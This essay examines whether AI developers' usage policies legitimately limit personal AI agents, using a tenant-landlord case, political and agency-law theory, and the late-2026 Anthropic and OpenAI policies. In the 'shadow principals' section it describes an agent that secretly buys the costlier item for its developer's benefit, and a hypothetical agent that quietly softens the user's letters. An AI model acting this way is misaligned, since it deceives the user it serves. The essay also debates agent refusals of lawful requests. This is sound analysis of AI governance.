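# Are AI companies' usage policies legitimate limits on personal AI agents?

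## Personal agents, company rules and the meaning of legitimacy

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, its user, such as sending messages, buying goods or filing forms. The developer, the company that trains the underlying model, sets the terms for its use. Those terms include a usage policy, which is a published list of uses that are forbidden or allowed only under certain conditions, and which forms part of the developer's contract with the user. Many of its rules protect third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the developer whom the agent's actions affect. Legislatures, bar associations and medical boards also write rules of this kind, usually under some grant of power from the public. A company can cite its ownership of the product, but people disagree about whether ownership is enough to make its rules legitimate.

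Suppose a tenant has gone six weeks without heating and tells an agent to find the landlord's home address, gather public records on the landlord's family and debts, and write to the landlord's other tenants and lenders about the broken boiler. Suppose also that all of this is legal where they live. The agent writes a complaint to the housing authority but declines the rest, because the developer's usage policy forbids building files on private individuals. The rule may well be sensible, since the landlord's family isn't responsible for the boiler. But no legislature passed it, the landlord never asked for it, and the tenant agreed to it only in the way people agree to terms of service.

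### How a usage policy reaches an agent

A usage policy takes effect through contract, model training, automatic blocking, and action against the user's account. These four methods differ a good deal in how much choice they leave the user.

The user promises by contract to follow the policy, but the promise alone can't prevent a violation. The tenant could still make the request, or falsely describe it as research, and the developer would have grounds for complaint afterwards. Most laws work the same way, since people can break them and face the consequences.

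So developers also train the model to follow the rules. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the usual sequence. At first the model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents that reflect no particular set of values. The developer then fine-tunes it on prompts paired with preferred responses. Next, a classifier scores the model's answers, and further training makes low-scoring answers less likely. The classifier may learn to score from human judgements, or another language model may do the judging.

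In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes Anthropic's version of this, called Constitutional AI. One copy of the model writes two answers to each prompt, and another copy ranks them against written principles. Anthropic then trains the model on the rankings. Lazar noticed that the principles in Anthropic's first "constitution" overlapped, repeated one another and had no order of priority, which left most of the interpreting to the model. If the tenant's agent learned its caution this way, quite possibly no employee ever decided how the rule applies to landlords.

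Automatic blocking uses a filter outside the model to screen requests, answers or attempted actions and stop any it classes as a violation. To the user, this can look much the same as a trained refusal. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives the early example of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, which automatically enforced ambiguous terms of service and left users no recourse. Lazar calls this technological management, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term for making unwanted conduct impossible instead of penalising it.

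Last, the developer can warn the user, or suspend or close the account. Suspending or closing it stops the agent's unrelated tasks too. For example, a tenant who loses the account over a request about the landlord's address also loses the agent that was renewing the car insurance.

The tenant can still break the rules despite a contract or a threat of suspension, but training and filters mostly prevent the tenant from using this agent to do so.

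### Good rules, rightful rules and accepted rules

We can ask three questions about the rule on private individuals: whether it is a good rule, whether the developer had the right to make it, and whether tenants and landlords accept the developer as the maker of such rules. People arguing about AI companies often switch between these questions, usually because they dislike a particular refusal and use the first objection that comes to mind.

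Whether a decision is correct is a separate question from whether the people who made it had the right to make it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps on their phones depended on. They chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not supply data to the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar sets aside whether the companies weighed privacy against health correctly. They may have, but it still seems odd to Lazar that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to settle the matter for everyone. Conversely, a legislature can be fully entitled to pass a housing law and still pass a foolish one.

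In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate entitlement by asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, gets to decide someone's bail conditions. Joe might have excellent judgement about bail, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to turn up in court.

### Legitimacy as recognition

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri focuses mainly on acceptance in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). Abiri follows the political theorist David Beetham in using "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. "Recognition" is a clearer word for that belief because "legitimacy" can then refer to whether the power is actually exercised rightfully.

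Abiri separates recognition from alignment, the technical work of getting a model to pursue the right objectives safely. The evidence for keeping them separate comes from social media. Platforms let vastly more people publish and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets seen. The firms responded by imitating courts. Meta set up its Oversight Board, a chartered body that issues reasoned opinions on the company's content decisions. Abiri grants that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary and discipline a company's reasoning. They help justify how Meta moderates speech, but they don't address why Meta should be the one doing it.

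Abiri offers three principles for making rules that people might recognise as legitimate. Integration means making the rules through a channel that a political community already treats as having authority, such as a statute, an agency's rulemaking, an industry code supervised by a regulator, or a professional order with public duties. Familiarity means that ordinary people can find the rules, written in plain language and stable categories, and can foresee what the system will do. To support this, Abiri asks for public change logs and advance notice of important rule changes. Contestation means that a person can challenge a decision, get an impartial reconsideration by a published deadline, and receive reasons and a remedy. The provider must not be able to choose which challenges the reviewer hears.

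A developer could do well on familiarity right away by writing clearly. It could partly provide for contestation by setting up an appeals unit that is truly separate from the staff who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman above it. But it cannot achieve integration on its own. Abiri's most ambitious suggestion, public constitutional AI, is meant to fill this gap. It would still use written principles to steer a model, but a public body would adopt the principles, publish its reasons and amend them through public procedures.

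Recognition is an awkward test of whether a power is rightful, though, because people can come to accept a power that has done little to deserve it. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents in China see policies as more legitimate. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri takes the finding as evidence that publishing rules and applying them consistently affects whether people see them as legitimate, but warns that organisations can adopt these practices for show while changing little else. A developer might win recognition for a bad rule through good public relations, or never win it for a fair rule.

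At least in the United States, developers have not won much public trust so far. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. In the same survey, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

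Poll results on who should govern AI vary with the wording of the question. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews in August and September of that year, half of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI and only 35% trusted the federal government. Independent experts came top with 56%. They also came top in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where respondents could pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. In that poll, 48% picked independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Both polls asked about the safety and regulation of AI in general, so someone who wants the government to have the last word on dangerous models might still be happy for a company to decide what its agent will do about a landlord.

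### The right to govern

Whether a power deserves acceptance is a question for political philosophy, and Lazar has done the most to apply that tradition to AI companies. Lazar starts from the claim that power needs justifying even when its holder uses it well. If A has power over B, B loses liberty because A might interfere wrongfully, and the two are less equal because A stands above B. If A has power over B, C and D, the four are not governing themselves together.

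Good results do not remove these objections. If A acts well only because A feels like it, the others are still exposed to a change of mood, and they have no say if they disagree with A about which results are good. So Lazar sets three standards. Power should serve justified ends (the "what"). Its holder should follow proper procedure, which includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and accepting challenge and review (the "how"). And the holder should have the authority to wield it (the "who"). Most philosophers call the last standard "legitimacy", but Lazar calls it "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for procedure. The everyday idea of a rightful power to make and enforce rules covers both procedure and authority.

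Lazar holds that the authority to govern a community must come from that community, through democratic procedures. Lazar allows exceptions for emergencies, but they should be rare. Even the Oversight Board fails this test, because its power comes from Facebook's unilateral decision to create it, though Lazar finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedure impeccable. In 2024, before the policies now in force, Lazar wrote that developers of language models concentrated on the "what" and settled safety questions by themselves, out of public view.

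Lazar uses an imaginary city called Pre-Emptopolis to answer the objection that a developer coerces nobody, since it sends no police and imposes no fines. The city's inhabitants spend most of their lives inside software that makes wrongdoing impossible. Attempts at theft or assault do not execute, and messages that break the designers' norms never arrive. The city needs no law or punishment because nobody can disobey. Yet anyone living there would want to know what gave the designers the right to choose which actions to allow, especially if the designers were a for-profit company.

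The thought experiment shows that authority can be in question without coercion, but it is less clear how much it tells us about the tenant. The tenant does not live in Pre-Emptopolis and could still get everything the agent refused to collect with a browser, a telephone and an afternoon at the land registry. For now, then, the developer has governed one tool, not the person. Lazar would reply that this is changing. Lazar describes agents that might become universal intermediaries, through which people do everything they do with computers, and argues that people will not give them up because the benefits are too great. The more people do through agents, the closer an agent's refusal comes to a prohibition on the user. Lazar includes this in the standard itself, arguing that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more it matters that authority over it comes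 from them.

### Shadow principals, and the limits of loyalty

Abiri and Lazar write about the public and its rulers. The tenant's more personal complaint is that the agent was supposed to work for the tenant.

Agency law governs situations in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Many lawyers have used it to think about AI. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that agency law as it stands cannot adequately handle the developer's role. The developer designed the AI agent and keeps shaping its conduct, but it is not the principal in the usual sense, because the agent purports to act for the user. Lee calls the developer a shadow principal, whose influence is persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. Lee would keep agency law and rework its tools to take account of this extra party.

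A few months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the same phrase more broadly in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, to cover advertisers and platforms as well as the companies that make models. Several such parties may be involved at once. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts and application developers, along with users, among those who jointly shape what an agent does, so a user whose agent refuses a request may not be able to tell whose rule caused the refusal.

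The term "shadow principal" sounds like an accusation, and sometimes the accusation is justified. Riedl and Desai give the clearest example of disloyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never find out about the cheaper offer. A human agent who made this purchase would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act only for the principal's benefit in everything done within the relationship.

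The tenant's case differs because the agent said what it would not do, so the tenant can do it some other way. The developer made no money from the refusal, and the agent did the part it accepted, the complaint to the housing authority, as well as it could. The refusal limits the agent's loyalty, since the user gets less help than they wanted and knows it. Disloyalty means serving somebody else while appearing to serve the user. If the agent had agreed to write to the other tenants and then quietly toned the letters down to suit the developer, that would have been disloyal, even if the policy behind it was admirable.

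Human agents' loyalty has limits too. Riedl and Desai state the plainest one: "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." That limit does not help the developer here, because the tenant asked for nothing unlawful. A better parallel is that human agents must consent to act and can turn down a lawful job. The parallel is only partial because software does not consent, so in practice the developer turns down the job, after supplying the tenant with an assistant. How fair that is must depend a lot on what the developer disclosed beforehand.

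Disclosure also matters more for AI agents than for human ones, because the other safeguards are weaker. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual means of keeping an agent honest, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. A user who cannot detect disloyalty as it happens needs to know in advance whose rules the agent follows.

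### Ownership, rule and five questions

The company can argue that the agent is its product, so if the agent finds the landlord's home address and someone is then hurt there, the company helped. That argument is hard to dismiss, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves a larger version of the same worry. Nobody has to lend a van to a neighbour who means to frighten someone with it, and the van's owner needs no public mandate to refuse. Lazar allows for this, saying that where people act within a domain over which they properly have sole authority, the questions of who decides and how are trivial, because the owner decides however she likes. The landlord's interests also matter, and since the landlord is not a party to the contract between the tenant and the company, perhaps nobody in the transaction will consider them if the company does not.

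The van's owner, however, is refusing only one neighbour, while a large developer gives its answer to millions of people and can change it for all of them overnight. At that scale, the refusal begins to work as a rule about what tenants may do to landlords, and owning a product has never given anyone the right to make such rules. If it did, the developer could also stop its agents from helping anyone organise a tenants' union. Critics could then call the rule a bad one, but they could not argue that the company had no right to make it.

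Each argument seems right about some cases. The disagreement is over whether a given rule governs only the developer's own affairs or everyone else's too. Ownership cannot settle that, because the developer owns the product either way. Five more specific questions help, and most of the reasons for asking them come from the accounts above.

1. Who authorised the rule? This is Lazar's question about authority and the point of Abiri's principle of integration. They would accept different answers. Lazar looks for democratic authorisation by the people whom the rule governs, whereas Abiri would also credit an industry code that a regulator supervises, or the rules of a recognised profession.

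2. Whom does it protect? Lazar's demand for justified ends supports this one, and Lee's account of the developer as a shadow principal gives it an edge. A rule that shields the landlord's family is a different thing from a rule that shields a company with which the developer does business, even if both produce the same refusal.

3. Is the rule public, and does the developer apply it equally? Abiri's familiarity covers publication, and Lazar's procedural standard adds that the powerful must treat like cases alike. For the tenant the telling comparison would be a property company that asks the same agent to build files on people applying for its flats.

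4. Can somebody independent review its use? Abiri's contestation is the main support, and Lazar asks for much the same under procedure. Independence is the hard part. Abiri cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek on the Oversight Board, which made Meta more transparent and yet depended on Meta for its data and for any follow-through.

5. Can the user leave? Here the support is less direct. Stocker and Lehr warn that users may come to depend on an agent without understanding what that dependence involves, and that an agent's memory of its user can become a means of locking the user in. Lazar treats the difficulty of leaving as a fact about the world which makes the other standards necessary, and does not offer it as a standard. It belongs on the list because the company's best argument relies on it. The van owner's refusal is harmless largely because there are other vans.

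The last question, about exit, affects how much the others matter. If the tenant can move to another agent in an afternoon and take the correspondence and records along, it matters less that nobody elected the developer. But if every capable agent comes from a few companies with nearly identical policies, leaving achieves little and the lack of authorisation becomes a serious problem. Statutes offer little chance of exit, since a tenant cannot switch legislatures because of a dispute over a boiler. Their legitimacy therefore depends on the answers to the other four questions, which are not always satisfactory.

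## The rules Anthropic and OpenAI put into force in November 2026

Two of the largest developers rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026, so we can apply the five questions to actual wording. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced its new policy on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own on 21 October, and it took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is organized much like a statute, with general prohibitions, a schedule of high-risk uses, and exclusions from that schedule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are much shorter and group their bans under headings such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy".

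Both policies apply to agents, but Anthropic's is explicit that users are "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" follow it, including "actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". A tenant who switches on an agent to renew the car insurance has presumably deployed one. Agency law also makes principals answer for much of what their agents do, but here the user answers for an agent that a shadow principal helped to shape. That seems fair if the user asked for something forbidden, but it is harder to defend if the agent misread a harmless instruction, since the user could not inspect its training and may not have watched every step.

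### Four kinds of rule

Many of the rules only repeat the law. Anthropic bans human trafficking, malware, forged documents, the infringement of intellectual property, and the violation of any other applicable law. OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services". A software company needs no special authority to forbid trafficking, because the law already forbids it. But the company does add its own enforcement. Anthropic can act against an account on mere suspicion, without a court finding that anyone broke the law.

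Other rules protect third parties from treatment that is often legal. Anthropic forbids using Claude to mock a stranger's body, or to privately rate acquaintances for trustworthiness unless they have consented or at least been told, though people may do both in most places. OpenAI forbids guessing people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Both companies require human review of important decisions about other people. For example, if a property company uses Claude to reject a rental application, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the company must tell the applicant that it used AI.

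Whether a usage rule repeats the law or goes beyond it depends on where the user lives. Several of OpenAI's privacy rules, including those on workplace emotions, facial recognition databases and predicting crime from personal traits, closely follow prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, so they repeat the law for a user in Lisbon but go beyond it for a user in Ohio. A legislature did authorise something like these rules, but people in Ohio had no vote in electing it.

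A smaller group of rules protects the user. Both companies ban the promotion of suicide and eating disorders. Anthropic's wording covers a person who asks for methods of restricting food, so the person breaking the rule is also the one it protects. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, and both companies have rules on licensed advice that partly protect the person receiving it. OpenAI also bans academic dishonesty under the heading "Empower people", next to a statement that people should be able to make decisions about their lives.

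It is unclear whom some rules protect. Anthropic, for instance, bans erotic chats even between Claude and a consenting adult, which could be for the user's good or the company's reputation. OpenAI's list has no equivalent ban for adults, and Anthropic's does not mention gambling. A user who dislikes one company's rule on such matters can go to the other.

The last group of rules protects the company or its models. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without permission. OpenAI's rule covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, but it also applies to people who write training tasks, score answers or filter data for such a model, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI also forbids extracting "protected reasoning", the step-by-step working that the model does not show in its final answer. A hobbyist who trained a small model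 on old Claude conversations would need Anthropic's permission, while whether OpenAI's rule covered training on ChatGPT conversations would depend on what the small model was for.

OpenAI had a recent reason to be this specific. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 September that it had broken up a coordinated attempt to extract this hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, and OpenAI later found a related group of over 15,000 users.

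OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but the rule prohibits training a competing model even if it has excellent safeguards, and allows training a non-competing model even if it has none. A company is entitled to protect its business by contract, but it should not get credit for protecting the public by doing so.

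OpenAI also requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Infobae gives the examples of model routers and AI gateways, which let people reach models through an intermediary. Such services can make it easier to switch developers, so the rule could affect users' ability to switch, depending on how freely OpenAI grants approval.

Anthropic's new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" got most of the headlines. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company said the rule was for extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic did not immediately answer CBS's question about what counts as abusive. The main penalty is mild. Claude will usually just end the conversation,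 according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*

*Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk, notes that Anthropic does not claim Claude is conscious but seems to regard modest safeguards such as this rule as sensible in case future systems have some moral status. Critics reply that such rules encourage people to attribute feelings to a prediction engine.

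Ownership supports this rule better than almost any other in the policy, since a van's owner may object to a neighbour who kicks it. If Claude is only a product, Anthropic needs no further reason to set the terms on which people use it. But the argument from moral status undermines the argument from ownership, because if people can wrong Claude, owning it is a strange qualification for deciding how everyone should treat it. For now, the rule restricts users so little that this conflict hardly matters.

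### Pressing a legislator about a housing bill

Suppose the legislature is considering a bill to fine landlords who leave a home without heating. The tenant asks an agent to write to the local legislator, and to draft and send forty neighbours a message asking them to do the same.

OpenAI's policy forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". It links to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines political campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A bill before a legislature is none of these, so the tenant is not campaigning. But the policy lists lobbying separately, and *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says only that the lobbying rule also applies, without defining lobbying. In ordinary English, lobbying includes pressing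 a legislator about a bill.

OpenAI's examples help a little. OpenAI lets advocates use its models for research, internal memos and remarks that a person will deliver, so the agent could probably prepare talking points for a call to the legislator's office. The message to the neighbours looks more like the automated outreach that OpenAI forbids for everyone, whether or not they belong to a registered organisation. Having the tenant read each message before it goes out may not help, because OpenAI forbids segmented campaign messages even when a human reviews them. Those examples are about elections, however, and careful readers could easily disagree about whether they apply to a housing bill.

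Anthropic would allow most of the request. Its current policy forbids automated messages to officials at scale that hide their artificial origin, as well as fake personas and hidden sponsorship. The tenant's own letter and an honest appeal to real neighbours break none of these rules. If the agent invented thirty of the neighbours, it would break the ban on fake personas.

Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy* (2024) banned all lobbying, including direct communication with officials to influence particular legislation, so it forbade even a single letter to a legislator. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that users had complained about the ban's effect on policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the company replaced the ban with rules against deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. In October 2026 it loosened the rule on targeting.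 Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that personalised targeting is now allowed for purposes such as preparing voter information in different languages, though deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain forbidden.

United States law would allow the whole request. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and federal lobbying law mainly requires paid lobbyists to register and report. Some states also require reports from people who spend above a certain amount on getting the public to contact legislators, but forty emails are unlikely to cost that much. OpenAI breaks no law by refusing, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Courts would very probably strike down a law banning citizens from using software to lobby their legislature, even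 though a company can make such a rule.

OpenAI has decent reasons for caution. One person with an agent can now produce ten thousand different letters, and legislators who cannot tell them from real ones may stop reading their mail. A company may also find bulk political text easier to detect than lies in it. OpenAI describes its campaign limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. They have already had some time, since the ban was in OpenAI's policy in 2023. Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported that the company was then working on a classifier to flag large amounts of campaign or lobbying material. Anthropic's narrower rule addresses the same danger by forbidding the deception itself, and leaves the tenant free to write. Even if OpenAI has good reasons to keep the broader ban, it could at least define "lobbying".

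### Compiling a landlord's court record

The tenant's second request is to search the public court files for every case involving the landlord in the past ten years and summarise them for a hearing about the heating.

Two of Anthropic's rules might forbid the tenant's search of court files. The first forbids targeting or tracking people or their property without consent by monitoring, for example, their location, online activities or associations, and it also covers the analysis of data already collected. A single search of court files does not seem to be monitoring of that kind. The second forbids compiling dossiers or aggregating personal information "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target", so whether it applies depends on the tenant's purpose, which is to get a working boiler. A tribunal's fine would harm the landlord in one sense, but the clause cannot sensibly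 cover that, because then nobody could use Claude to prepare a lawsuit.

The policy's exceptions include "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts". The tenant is neither, so this exception helps the tenant only if "legal research" is read separately from the rest of the phrase. Business Today summarises the exceptions more broadly, as leaving legal research permitted.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page with examples, makes the policy less clear. It tells users not to have agents compile personal information into profiles based on "personal circumstances", without mentioning purpose. A list of someone's debts and lawsuits could easily count as such a profile. When Anthropic published the page in 2025, it said the guidance was not meant to replace or supersede the policy, so the tenant's research should still be allowed, though the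 tenant may have no one to appeal to. The research would be forbidden if the tenant planned to send the file to the landlord's lenders as punishment. Under Anthropic's wording, the same research can be permitted or forbidden depending on how the agent judges the user's motives.

OpenAI's rules depend more on the information than on the motive. They forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by aggregating or profiling their "private or sensitive information without their authorization". Court files are public, so they are not private in the usual sense, but a bankruptcy or divorce is sensitive. OpenAI also forbids evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. A plain list of a landlord's court cases would probably be acceptable, but a conclusion that the landlord habitually neglects repairs might not be, although that is the part a tribunal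 would find useful.

American law restricts the use of this information more than its collection. Anyone can generally read and copy court files, though judges may seal them and some states restrict access to eviction records. Other laws apply if the tenant uses the results to stalk or defame the landlord. Federal law also regulates firms that sell background reports for screening tenants, but a tenant who compiles a file for a hearing does not count as one.

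Anthropic's policy allows a property company to use Claude to rank rental applications, provided that a qualified person reviews the result and the applicants know about the AI. The company may also track or analyse people who have agreed to it. The same rules apply to tenants, but a property company can put a consent box on its application form, and people who need a flat will tick it, while no landlord has to sign a form from a tenant. A rule that depends on consent therefore tends to favour whoever can demand it, even if the developer applies it with perfect consistency.

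### How the companies write and revise the rules

Each company writes its own policy. Neither document names the people who wrote it or records any disagreement among them, whereas a bill has sponsors and usually a public vote. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* say the company updates the policy to reflect what it learns about how people use its models. OpenAI describes its revisions similarly.

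Anthropic gave users five weeks' notice of its changes, and OpenAI gave thirty days'. That is respectable for a contract the company can rewrite by itself, and it satisfies Abiri's principle of familiarity. Anthropic keeps old versions on its website, so anyone can check that the company once banned letters to legislators.

OpenAI also publishes a changelog with fourteen entries going back to February 2021, when it clarified that people could not build tweet generators. The entries are short, and some describe substantive changes as clarifications. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had clarified its requirements for high-stakes uses, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) repeats this. The earlier text, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), required human review before high-stakes decisions were automated in areas such as housing and credit. The new text requires it for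 high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions. An agent that files a tenant's complaint with the housing authority is making a submission, even if nobody would call it a decision. The tenant can satisfy the rule by reading the complaint first, and probably should. This is one of the most important changes in the document for personal agents, but a user who read only the changelog would not learn of it.

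Neither company describes publishing a draft policy for public comment. US federal agencies normally have to do this before they make a binding rule, and then respond to the significant comments. Anthropic does listen to its users, whose complaints led it to end the lobbying ban in the 2025 revision. Anthropic also says that it works with outside policymakers, subject experts and civil society to evaluate its policies. Its *Election safeguards update* names three outside groups, including the think tank The Future of Free Speech, but their review covers how the models handle free expression and political conversations, not the drafting of the policy.

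This kind of consultation can improve a rule, but the company chooses whom to consult and what to do with the answers. Users can at least complain or switch to another company. Landlords, and the tenants whose applications a property company processes with Claude, may have no account and no obvious way to be heard.

### Exceptions for governments and approved partners

Both companies let some customers do things they forbid everyone else to do. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its verification programmes for people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences can also relax the automatic blocking of their requests. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners. It lists the factors it considers, such as the partner, the proposed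 use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only the use OpenAI has approved.

Exceptions can be consistent with equal treatment. Surgeons may cut people open and police officers may search houses, and few of us would want one rule for everybody. Equal treatment requires that people be treated differently only when their cases differ in a relevant way, and that outsiders can check this. A security researcher who can prove ownership of a network differs in a relevant way from a stranger probing it. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme resembles a licence if the company publishes the conditions and applies them to all applicants.

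The government exceptions are harder to check. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", which the company itself selects. When a statute exempts the police from a surveillance law, voters and courts can find the exemption in the statute. These exceptions are instead in contracts between the company and an agency, and the person under surveillance is not a party to the contract or the policy.

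A rule against tracking people also matters most when the customer is a government, because many governments have the means to follow someone's movements for a year, which few tenants could do to a landlord. A company's power to make exceptions therefore needs the most scrutiny for government customers, whose use the public can see least. OpenAI does keep some limits even for national security customers, including on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight. Governments may also want more than a company is willing to grant, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

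An ordinary user has much less room to negotiate. Anthropic's named programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, and neither would help a tenant whose agent had wrongly refused to summarise a court record. OpenAI's exceptions are for "specific partners", which do not seem to include individual users like this tenant.

### Did the user agree to all this?

The companies can answer most of these complaints by saying that users accepted the rules. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who uses the service agrees to the terms, including the usage policy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also treat use as agreement and provide for arbitration of disputes. Anthropic has sometimes asked for agreement more directly. According to its *Updates to our consumer terms*, existing users got a notification in the app in 2025 and had until 8 October to accept.

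Lawyers have argued for most of a century about contracts like these, which they call contracts of adhesion because one side writes the terms and the other can only accept or reject them. Friedrich Kessler's *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943) explained that rejecting them often doesn't help, because the firm may have a monopoly or its competitors may all use the same clauses. Such a firm can effectively legislate by contract. On the housing bill, the tenant is better off than Kessler feared, because OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules and the tenant can take the letter to Claude.

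Very few people read the terms, though. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part. That is probably too few readers to support a common defence of standard terms, that a few careful readers are enough to keep firms honest on everyone's behalf. Journalists can do some of the reading instead, but in October 2026 they mostly wrote about cruelty to chatbots.

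The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) offers the companies a better defence. In Llewellyn's view, people who sign a standard form agree to a few central terms and to the general type of deal. They also give a kind of blanket assent to the other terms, as long as those are not unreasonable and do not gut the central bargain. That describes the tenant quite well. Someone who signs up for an assistant has surely given blanket assent to a ban on malware, whether or not they read it. That assent would not cover a clause that let the agent secretly favour certain sellers, because such a clause would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The undefined ban on lobbying is somewhere in between, since many people would be surprised to learn that an assistant they pay for may not help them write to their own representative.

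Users who really consented can hardly complain about losing a service after breaking its conditions, but their consent doesn't give the company authority over anyone else. Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Boilerplate* (2013) that firms damage democratic government, as well as the people who accept their terms, when they use mass contracts to replace rights that legislatures have granted. A usage policy usually doesn't take away the right itself, since the tenant can still write to the legislator by hand, though Lazar's point about growing reliance on agents applies here too.

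Leaving a provider also helps much less with the rest of the contract. Loyal Agents, a project to get providers of AI agents to accept defined duties to their users, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. It sorted terms into four types: those that expressly deny any agency or fiduciary relationship, those that only shift risk to the user, those that do neither, and those that accept duties such as loyalty, care or confidentiality. All four products' terms were of the second type. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better tier made no material difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, and xAI, the maker of Grok, at $100 or the fees paid.

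Kessler's description fits here. A user who dislikes the rule on lobbying can change developers, but no user would have found a promise of loyalty in any of the four. The November policies from Anthropic and OpenAI tell users in some detail what they must not do to other people through an agent, but neither promises that the agent will put the user's interests ahead of the company's.

The survey points to a way around this. A business that builds an agent on another company's model can promise its customers loyalty, whatever the developer's terms say. But the business must also follow the developer's usage policy. Its promise could keep the agent from favouring a seller, but could not exempt the tenant's letter from a ban on lobbying.

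## Lawyers: who limits what a representative may do for a client

None of the four AI products in the Loyal Agents survey promises its users loyalty. Lawyers do promise their clients loyalty, and American lawyers have argued for more than a century about its limits. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets and pursue the client's aims, but also owes duties to courts, opponents and strangers that the client usually can't waive.

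Most of these limits come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, drafts for the states. The Preamble in *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* describes a lawyer as a representative of clients, an officer of the legal system and a public citizen. The drafters admitted that these roles conflict. A comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with that state's version gives clients the final say over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations. Those obligations are the closest thing lawyers have to a usage policy, because some of them go further than the law that binds everyone else.

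### A landlord with something to hide

Suppose the tenant sues the landlord over the heating and wins $12,000. The landlord then visits a lawyer with a plan to sign a spare flat over to a brother, move some savings into the brother's account, and tell the tenant there is nothing left to collect. The landlord is now the client, and the tenant is the third party who needs protection.

Rule 1.2(d) applies first and, in the American Bar Association's wording, bars a lawyer from advising or helping a client to do something "that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent". The lawyer may still discuss the legal consequences of any plan and help the client work out in good faith what the law means. So this lawyer can't prepare the deed, but can explain that courts may undo a transfer made to cheat a creditor, point out which property creditors can't take, and offer to negotiate payment by instalments.

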